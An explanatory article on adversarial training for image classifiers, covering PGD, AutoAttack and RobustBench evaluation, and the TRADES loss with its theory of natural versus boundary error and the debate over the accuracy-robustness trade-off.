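# Loss functions for adversarial training that balance clean accuracy and boundary robustness

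## Adversarial examples, robust training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training trains a machine learning model, most often an image classifier, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the model's answer. An attack algorithm alters each training image to make the model fail, and the model then learns from the altered image and its correct label. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes this as the approach researchers widely recognise as most effective and practical. Networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than networks that never see an attack, and much research has gone into reducing these extra mistakes by redesigning the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

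### Classifiers, cross-entropy and KL divergence

An image classifier takes in pixel values and produces one score, called a logit, for each of K classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class y, or −log p_y. It is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to lower the average cross-entropy over the training images.

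Cross-entropy compares a prediction with a label. Some losses also compare two predictions with each other, and for that they commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose a model gives a photograph 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and gives an altered copy 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence of the first prediction from the second is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), which is about 0.23. Swapping the two predictions gives about 0.31, so their order is a design choice. The divergence is zero only when the predictions are identical, so it is positive here even though the model answers "cat" both times. Computing it doesn't require a label. If the first prediction, P, puts all its probability on the correct class y, the formula reduces to −log q_y,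 which is the cross-entropy of the second prediction.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, a strong image network of the time, changed its answer to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still uses the picture to introduce the subject.

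Goodfellow and his co-authors explained adversarial examples as the combined effect of many small input changes. If a linear unit has n weights of average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction that raises the output will raise it by εmn. Each input moves by only ε, but the total change in output grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands. Deep networks are not linear, but the researchers argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

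The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, and researchers require some norm of δ to stay within a budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value up or down by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it across many. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 colour values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of half the full range in one value, or of about 2.3 steps in all of them. Moving every value by eight steps would give an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is a good deal milder than the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

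Images of that size come from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format, but in 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual version, has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Some early experiments used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The networks are often WideResNets, whose names give depth and then width. For example, WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times as many channels in each block as the basic design.

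### PGD and classic adversarial training

Goodfellow and his co-authors found their perturbations with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean image x.
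2. Holding the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the current pixel values, and keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back into the budget. For ℓ∞ this means resetting any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and keeping all values between 0 and 1.
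5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method around this attack. Their objective, which defines classic adversarial training, is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

L is the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximisation models an attacker looking for the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer minimisation trains the network to keep the loss low on the changed images. In practice the two alternate. For each batch, PGD produces perturbed copies of the images, and the network then takes one ordinary training step on those copies with the true labels. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and his co-authors used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8, both on the 0 to 255 scale.

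The inner problem has many local maxima, and PGD could easily stop at a poor one. To check, the team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and compared the losses it reached. The maxima lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. The team therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. For the outer step, Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. However, the theorem assumes a smoothness that these networks lack, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. The support for this step is therefore empirical, based on the steady fall in adversarial loss during training.

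The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues also found that small networks trained against a strong attacker could end up predicting the same class for every image, even when they could classify clean images well after ordinary training.

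### Why early robustness scores misled

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Natural error is 1 minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy.

An ideal measure of robustness would count the images on which no allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Accuracy under the strongest attack tried is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

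In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. For instance, a defence may pass the image through a step with no usable derivative, or add randomness that makes each gradient unreliable. They designed attacks to get around these obstacles and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. Classic adversarial training, also among the nine, did not rely on masking and kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

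The same paper lists symptoms of masking. One is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. Another is that an attack that uses only the model's outputs succeeds more often than one with full access to the weights. A third is that an attack fails on some images even with no limit on how much it can change them, when it should always succeed.

Cross-entropy itself can also cause masking by accident. Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by ten leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.99995. As the probability on the correct class approaches 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy approaches zero, and at the limits of computer arithmetic it becomes exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated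 this on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues with 81.30% clean accuracy. The model's accuracy was 79.67% under an improved form of PGD that used cross-entropy, but 41.16% under a similar attack that used a different loss.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein also blamed PGD's fixed step size, which someone has to choose and which can stall the attack early, and the habit of testing with only one kind of attack. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence:

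- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, restarting from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on the difference-of-logits ratio. This loss divides the lead of the correct logit over a rival by a gap between other logits, so that rescaling all the logits has no effect.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores and no gradients.

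AutoAttack counts a model as robust on an image only if all four of its attacks fail. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 models from published defences, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The model released by Mądry and his co-authors fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for their own network, but not as a general rule for testing other models.

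The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores persists. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a fast, single-step form of adversarial training scored 51.31% under fifty-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The same architecture had 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy after plain FGSM training at 8/255. Shortened versions of AutoAttack can also slightly overstate robustness. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and three of the four attacks, and its scores were about half a point higher than the official ones.

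RobustBench, a public leaderboard and model collection, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The perturbation budgets are ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. To exclude gradient masking, Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when making a prediction. The software flags results that look unreliable. The maintainers also invite adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence, and list the lowest robust accuracy found for each model.

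The model table that Croce and colleagues distribute with the software lists a normally trained WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. The top entry, a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. That model and the newest leaderboard entries date from 2024.

### What the classic loss leaves out

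The top entry comes close to ordinary clean accuracy, but most robust models do not. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's models with normally trained ones. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. Bunzel found a published clean accuracy for exactly the same architecture for 41 of them, and these models trail it by 7.9 points on average, with gaps from about 2 to 16 points. Small differences mean little because the baselines were not retrained for the comparison, but the wide range still suggests that the drop in clean accuracy depends heavily on how a model is trained.

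Some of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness may be unavoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites Tsipras and colleagues, who showed that the two inherently conflict for certain data distributions, and Ilyas and colleagues, who traced the conflict to features that help predict the label on clean images but that small perturbations easily disturb.

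The classic objective gives the trainer little control over the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness because it contains only the loss at the perturbed image. The attacker may leave the image unchanged, so the clean loss can never exceed the worst-case loss, and reducing the worst-case loss puts some indirect pressure on the clean loss. But two models with the same worst-case loss count as equally good, even if one is far more accurate on clean images. The only setting that shifts the balance is ε, and changing it also changes the attack that the model learns to resist. In the single-step experiments of *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one method reached 89.02% clean accuracy when trained with ε = 2/255 and 79.81% with ε = 8/255.

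An earlier loss, from Goodfellow and colleagues, did have a separate clean term. It was α times the cross-entropy on the clean image plus 1 − α times the cross-entropy on its FGSM version. They set α to 0.5 and saw no need to try other values. On MNIST, training with this loss cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but FGSM is a weak attack. The classic method that replaced it dropped both the clean term and the weight. TRADES restored both in 2019. Its loss, as *SORA* (2026) describes it, is the clean cross-entropy plus a weighted penalty on the KL divergence between the model's clean and adversarial predictions.

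## TRADES: splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error

TRADES separates two ways a classifier can fail under attack. The classifier may misclassify the clean input, or it may classify the clean input correctly while some perturbation within the budget moves it across the decision boundary. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) measured these failures as natural error and boundary error, showed that the two add up to the robust error, and built a loss with one term for each.

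### The decomposition

The theory covers two classes, with labels y = −1 and y = +1. The network outputs a single score f(x) whose sign is the prediction, so f(x)y is positive when the prediction is correct. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. Write B(x, ε) for all inputs within the budget ε of x. For a random input X with label Y, the three errors are:

$$R_{nat}(f) = \Pr[\,f(X)Y \le 0\,]$$

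$$R_{rob}(f) = \Pr[\,\text{some } X' \in B(X,\epsilon) \text{ has } f(X')Y \le 0\,]$$

$$R_{bdy}(f) = \Pr[\,f(X)Y > 0 \text{ and some } X' \in B(X,\epsilon) \text{ has } f(X')f(X) \le 0\,]$$

These are the natural, robust and boundary errors. The claim is that

$$R_{rob}(f) = R_{nat}(f) + R_{bdy}(f).$$

To prove the decomposition, first suppose X is misclassified, so f(X)Y ≤ 0. The attacker can choose X' = X, so X counts towards both the natural error and the robust error. Now suppose X is correctly classified, so f(X)Y > 0. Then f(X) and Y have the same sign, so f(X')Y ≤ 0 exactly when f(X')f(X) ≤ 0. The attacker therefore succeeds exactly when X counts towards the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so the two probabilities add up to the robust error. The argument holds for any norm, data distribution or network, and it extends to ten classes if "a different predicted class"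 replaces "the opposite sign".

For a tested model, the boundary error is simply clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. RobustBench has AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for the classic model that Mądry and colleagues released and for the original TRADES model:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
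| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |

TRADES has 2.22 points more natural error and 11.26 points less boundary error, so its robust error is 9.04 points lower. The comparison slightly favours TRADES because its evaluation used ε = 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314). The boundary errors are also lower bounds, because AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Replacing error counts with a surrogate loss

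Gradient descent cannot minimise either error directly. Each input contributes 0 or 1, so a small change in the weights usually leaves the error unchanged and the gradient is zero. Training therefore usually minimises a surrogate loss φ, a function of the margin α = f(x)y that is large when the margin is negative and small when it is well above zero. The average surrogate loss is R_φ(f) = E[φ(f(X)Y)].

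A low surrogate loss is useful only if it leads to a low error rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore require φ to be *classification-calibrated*, a condition from a 2006 paper by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. Let η be the probability that an input x belongs to the positive class. If the network gives x the score α, its expected surrogate loss there is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha).$$

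H(η) is the lowest value of this loss over all scores, and H⁻(η) is the lowest value over scores that predict the less likely class or are exactly zero. Zhang (2019), in slides for a talk also called *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describes H⁻ as the best loss available to a classifier that disagrees with the Bayes optimal classifier. The Bayes optimal classifier always picks the more likely class, so no other classifier has a lower natural error. Calibration requires H⁻(η) > H(η) whenever η is not exactly 1/2, so choosing the wrong class always raises the lowest achievable loss.

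With the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), the best score at an input whose label is positive with probability 0.8 is α = 1, which has an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Among scores that are zero or negative, the best is α = 0, with an expected loss of 1. Predicting the wrong class therefore raises the expected surrogate loss by at least 0.6. It also raises the error rate at that input by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

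The ψ-transform generalises this comparison. Let θ = |2η − 1| be the extra error from choosing the less likely class. Then ψ(θ) is the largest convex function that never exceeds H⁻ − H, so it gives a guaranteed minimum for the extra surrogate loss. The losses that Zhang and colleagues consider are:

| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | ψ(0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | θ | 0.60 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | θ | 0.60 |
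| Exponential | exp(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + exp(−α)) | ½(1 − θ)log₂(1 − θ) + ½(1 + θ)log₂(1 + θ) | 0.28 |

Bartlett and his co-authors turned this pointwise guarantee into one about whole classifiers. At every input where f picks the less likely class, the error rate rises by θ and the surrogate loss by at least ψ(θ). Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, Jensen's inequality lets the same relation hold on average:

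$$\psi\big(R_{nat}(f) - R_{nat}^*\big) \le R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*$$

A star marks the lowest value that any classifier can reach. The inequality does not cover ties, where the score is exactly zero. If the surrogate loss is 0.2 above its minimum, the natural error is at most 0.2 above its own minimum for the hinge loss and at most 0.6 above it for the exponential loss.

### Theorem 3.1: an upper bound on robust error

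Zhang and colleagues bound R_rob(f) − R*_nat, the gap between a model's robust error and the best possible natural error. If this gap is at most some small number, both the natural and the robust error lie within that number of their optimum, because robust error can never be lower than natural error. With β for the paper's 1/λ, Theorem 3.1 is:

$$R_{rob}(f) - R_{nat}^* \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \varphi\big(\beta f(X) f(X')\big)$$

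The derivation takes five steps.

1. By the decomposition, the left side equals (R_nat(f) − R*_nat) + R_bdy(f).
2. The calibration inequality bounds the first part by ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ).
3. The boundary error is at most the probability that X lies within ε of the decision boundary, whether or not the model classifies X correctly. This step removes the label Y from the second part.
4. That probability is the average of an indicator equal to 1 if some X' within the budget makes f(X)f(X') zero or negative, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the product by a positive β doesn't change its sign.
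5. Finally, φ(βf(X)f(X')) replaces the indicator. Where the indicator is 0, it is enough that φ is never negative. Where it is 1, φ must be at least 1.

The last step uses the theorem's condition φ(0) ≥ 1. That condition covers only a product of exactly zero, but the step also needs φ ≥ 1 for negative products. If φ never increases with the margin, φ(0) ≥ 1 guarantees this. All four losses in the table meet both requirements, so the omission matters little in practice. The condition φ(0) ≥ 1 also explains why the logistic loss uses a base-2 logarithm, since with the natural logarithm φ(0) would be only 0.69.

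Step 3 loosens the bound because an input that is both misclassified and close to the boundary is counted twice, once in each term. In return, the penalty compares the model's outputs at X and X' without using a label.

The theorem suggests minimising the sum of the two terms:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \varphi\big(\beta f(X) f(X')\big)\Big]$$

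The first term rewards correct predictions and the second pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ to simplify the implementation and rely on β to compensate. In this binary form, β is inside φ and rescales the scores, whereas in the multi-class training loss it multiplies the whole penalty. The theorem therefore motivates the multi-class loss but does not apply to it exactly.

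### What Theorem 3.2 adds

The upper bound can be tight when the loss approaches zero as the margin grows. For any gap between 0 and 1, there are a data distribution, a classifier and a value of β for which the bound is exact up to an arbitrarily small tolerance (Theorem 3.2).

The proof uses only two input points, and the positive class is at least as likely as the negative one at both. The classifier predicts the negative class everywhere, so it has no decision boundary. Its boundary error is therefore zero, and the whole gap is natural error. Since f(X)f(X') is always positive, a large enough β makes the penalty as small as desired. The two points' probabilities make the remaining calibration inequality as tight as the definition of ψ allows.

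So the theorem shows that the natural-error part of the bound cannot be improved for all distributions at once. Because its example has no boundary error, it does not show how closely the penalty follows a large boundary error, such as the one on CIFAR-10. It also does not help in choosing β, because the upper bound holds for every positive β and the tightness proof uses a value chosen to suit the constructed example.

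Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on real data, using a small convolutional network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 3s at ε = 0.1. They used the hinge loss and four values of β between 0.2 and 0.5. The right side exceeded the left by 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they took as confirmation that the bound is tight. But robust accuracy on this easy task was about 99.4%, so the left side was only about 0.006, and the right side was roughly twice as large.

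### An example where the two errors conflict

To motivate a loss with an adjustable balance, Zhang and colleagues constructed a distribution on which no classifier can do well on both clean accuracy and robustness. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divided this range into intervals of width ε with alternating labels, so inputs in the first interval are negative, those in the second are positive, and so on. With ε = 0.1, there are ten intervals.

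The Bayes classifier labels every interval correctly, so its natural error is 0. But every input lies within ε of an interval with the other label, so the attacker can always move it across the boundary. The boundary error and robust error are therefore both 1. A classifier that labels every input positive has a natural error of 1/2. It has no decision boundary, so its robust error is also 1/2.

No classifier has a lower robust error than that. Each input x in a negative interval forms a pair with x + ε in the positive interval to its right. A classifier that is robustly correct on x must also label x + ε negative, which is wrong, so it can be robustly correct on at most one input of each pair. Here the TRADES objective favours the Bayes classifier as β approaches zero and the constant classifier as β grows without limit.

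The conflict depends on the width of the intervals. If they were ten times as wide as ε, only inputs near an edge would be vulnerable. The Bayes classifier's robust error would fall to about 20%, while the constant classifier's would stay near 50%, so the Bayes classifier would have lower natural and robust error. In the original example, the attacker moves an input to a place where its true label is different, but the standard definition of robust error still counts any prediction other than the original label as wrong. SCORE, a later proposal, redefines robust error to address this. Small perturbations rarely change what a photograph shows, so the example proves that a conflict can exist but gives little reason to expect one in image classification.

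### The case for an unavoidable trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a more lifelike example. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean μy and variance 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but with d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the sign of their average is correct about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2μ = 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from μy to −μy, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. A change of 0.06 barely affects the strong feature, whose values are ±1.

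Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this distribution, any classifier with natural error e has robust accuracy of at most pe/(1 − p), which is 19e when p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy and at least 80% boundary error. One with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

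The trade-off arises because attacked inputs look exactly like certain clean ones. Suppose an input's strong feature agrees with its label, as it does 95% of the time, and the attacker makes its weak features resemble the other class. The attacked input then looks the same as a clean input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, which is the case for 5% of that class. A classifier that gets the attacked inputs right must misclassify those clean ones, so it can gain at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of added natural error.

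More data would not remove this limit, because it follows from the data distribution and applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of that distribution. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that a similar limit applies to images, where ordinary training exploits many weakly predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they used the full training sets. They also address the objection that human vision is both accurate and robust, noting that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore these brittle patterns.

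### Evidence that image classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that image data resemble these constructions. (Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, is among them.) For each training image they found the nearest training image from a different class, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and they did the same from test images to training images. These are the smallest distances on each dataset:

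| Dataset | Test to training | Training to training | Usual ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN figures exclude three of 73,257 training images, two of which are copies of one image with conflicting labels. The Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a similarly small number. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair is about 54 of the 255 brightness steps apart, and perturbing both images by the full budget would close only 16 of those steps.

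Yang and colleagues then proved that separation of this kind makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose that inputs from different classes lie at least 2r apart, and that a classifier picks the class containing the point closest to the input. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a perturbation of less than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the prediction doesn't change. The alternating-interval example and the example of Tsipras and colleagues don't satisfy this condition, because the classes touch in the first and overlap in the second.

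However, the theorem covers every image the distribution could produce, while the measurements cover only finite samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs from opposite classes must at least be too rare to appear in the test sets. Their inference is weaker than it looks, because points in high dimensions tend to lie far apart whatever their labels. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, which provably has a trade-off, would pass the same test. In a sample of 60,000 points with d = 10,000, the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, compared with a perturbation budget of 0.06. The measured distances rule out conflicting labels among the collected images, but they don't establish that a robust rule exists for new ones.

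In their training experiments on CIFAR-10, a network with classic adversarial training classified 99.84% of the clean training images correctly and about 93% of them under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network was accurate and robust on its training data, but most of that robustness did not carry over to test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, helped TRADES with β = 6. It narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 42.65 to 26.49 points and raised test accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. With classic adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy but not robust accuracy.

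### Limited data as the cause

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) attribute the loss of clean accuracy to limited training data. They argue that when perturbations are too small for people to notice, people are both accurate and robust classifiers, so no trade-off should remain with infinite data. On CIFAR-10, they found that the extra clean error from adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images.

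This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who saw the disadvantage appear as the training set grew. Both patterns can be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved that for simple models and weak attackers the gap first widens and then closes as training data increases.

Extra training examples can increase error even when their labels are correct, as Raghunathan and colleagues show in linear regression. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Of all the rules that fit this example, the one with the smallest coefficients is y = x₃. Its error comes entirely from ignoring x₁. If we add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target of 1, the smallest rule that fits both examples is y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃. The coefficient of x₁ is now closer to its true value, but x₂ has a coefficient of 0.5 when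 it should have 0. If x₂ varies much more than x₁ in the data, the second change adds more error than the first removes. With variances of 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. With enough further examples, only the true rule would fit.

Their remedy is robust self-training, an existing method. A normally trained model labels a large set of unlabelled images, which are then used alongside the original ones for adversarial training. They prove that, in the linear case, this never raises the standard error above that of ordinary training and lowers the robust error to the same level. On CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabelled images to classic adversarial training. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%, so both natural and boundary error fell. A model trained on the same extra images without attacks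 reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the extra data narrowed the gap in clean accuracy but did not close it.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that a shortage of data can severely limit robust accuracy. For any number of training examples n, there is a family of two-class problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists for each problem and a simple linear rule reaches 100% clean accuracy, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy. In these problems, an input consists of many random values of ±1 and one tiny number. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern of ±1 values, and the sign of the tiny number always indicates that label. A normal classifier uses the sign, but an attacker can remove it by setting the tiny number to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to know the rule, and it can only guess the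 labels of patterns that were missing from its training set.

With 50,000 examples, the number of training images in CIFAR-10, the construction needs only 23 dimensions. This gives about 4.2 million patterns, of which the training set covers at most 1.2%. Natural images are far more regular than this worst case. Still, Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found directions in CIFAR-10 images that account for a tiny share of the total variation but can be used to classify unperturbed images well, much like the tiny number in their proof.

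### How far robust training moves the boundary

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) addresses the dispute by comparing the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to one class with the region that the best robust classifier assigns to it. It measures the difference by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other. For a fixed distribution and a small perturbation budget ε, this distance is at most proportional to √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and to ε if it is smooth. The two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so a small shift in the boundary adds little natural error.

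The result assumes that the classifier can take any shape, that the data have continuous densities, and that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other just off the Bayes boundary. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a statement about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two results are instead compatible because Tsipras and colleagues chose a budget large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other, whereas the new rates apply to a single distribution as the budget shrinks.

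The rates improve greatly on earlier work by Morris and Murray, whose bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR image and the usual budget of 8/255, that factor is 0.999, so it hardly depends on the budget. The new exponents do not involve d, but in the smooth case the multiplying constant typically grows in proportion to d. For CIFAR images at the same budget, d times ε is about 96, while the ℓ∞ distance between two images is at most 1. The guarantee is therefore informative at that budget only if the remaining constant is very small.

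Morris and colleagues also give a version of their result for finite training sets, which requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension d. Even for boundaries with corners, it requires roughly ε^(−1.5d) examples, which exceeds 10^6,900 for CIFAR images. Real images fill only a small part of pixel space, so the true requirement is probably far lower. But an accurate and robust classifier may well exist and still be impossible to learn from 50,000 training images, and anyone training on a dataset of that size has to decide how much natural error to accept for a lower boundary error.

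## TRADES as a training loss: algorithm, results and unstable runs

In practice, researchers train image classifiers with a multi-class version of the TRADES objective. Write p(x) for the class probabilities that a network gives a clean image x, and p(x') for those it gives a perturbed copy x'. For an image with label y, the loss is

$$\text{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} D_{KL}\big(p(x) \parallel p(x')\big).$$

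The maximum in the second term is the robustness penalty, and β is its weight.

### Where the loss departs from the theorem

Theorem 3.1 bounds the robust error of a two-class classifier. The loss above differs from this bound in three ways, each of which weakens the guarantee.

The training loss omits ψ⁻¹ and uses β to compensate, but a constant weight can't reproduce a nonlinear function. With the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy in base 2), an excess loss of 0.01 still allows about 0.12 of excess natural error, so the sum of the two terms can be much smaller than the error it is supposed to bound.

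Multi-class problems need a different surrogate loss. Zhang and colleagues require it to be calibrated, meaning that minimising it also minimises the error rate, and cross-entropy qualifies. Their formula uses the same loss in both terms, so the penalty is a cross-entropy between two predictions. Researchers usually replace this with a KL divergence, which equals that cross-entropy minus the entropy of the clean prediction. That entropy doesn't depend on x', so both penalties have the same worst perturbation.

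The proof, however, requires a penalty of at least 1 whenever the predicted class changes. The KL divergence can be much smaller, so a small KL penalty doesn't guarantee a small boundary error. For example, if an attack moves a two-class prediction from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the class changes but the KL divergence is 0.0008, or about 0.005 after multiplying by β = 6. The base-2 cross-entropy between the same two predictions is just over 1, which meets the requirement.

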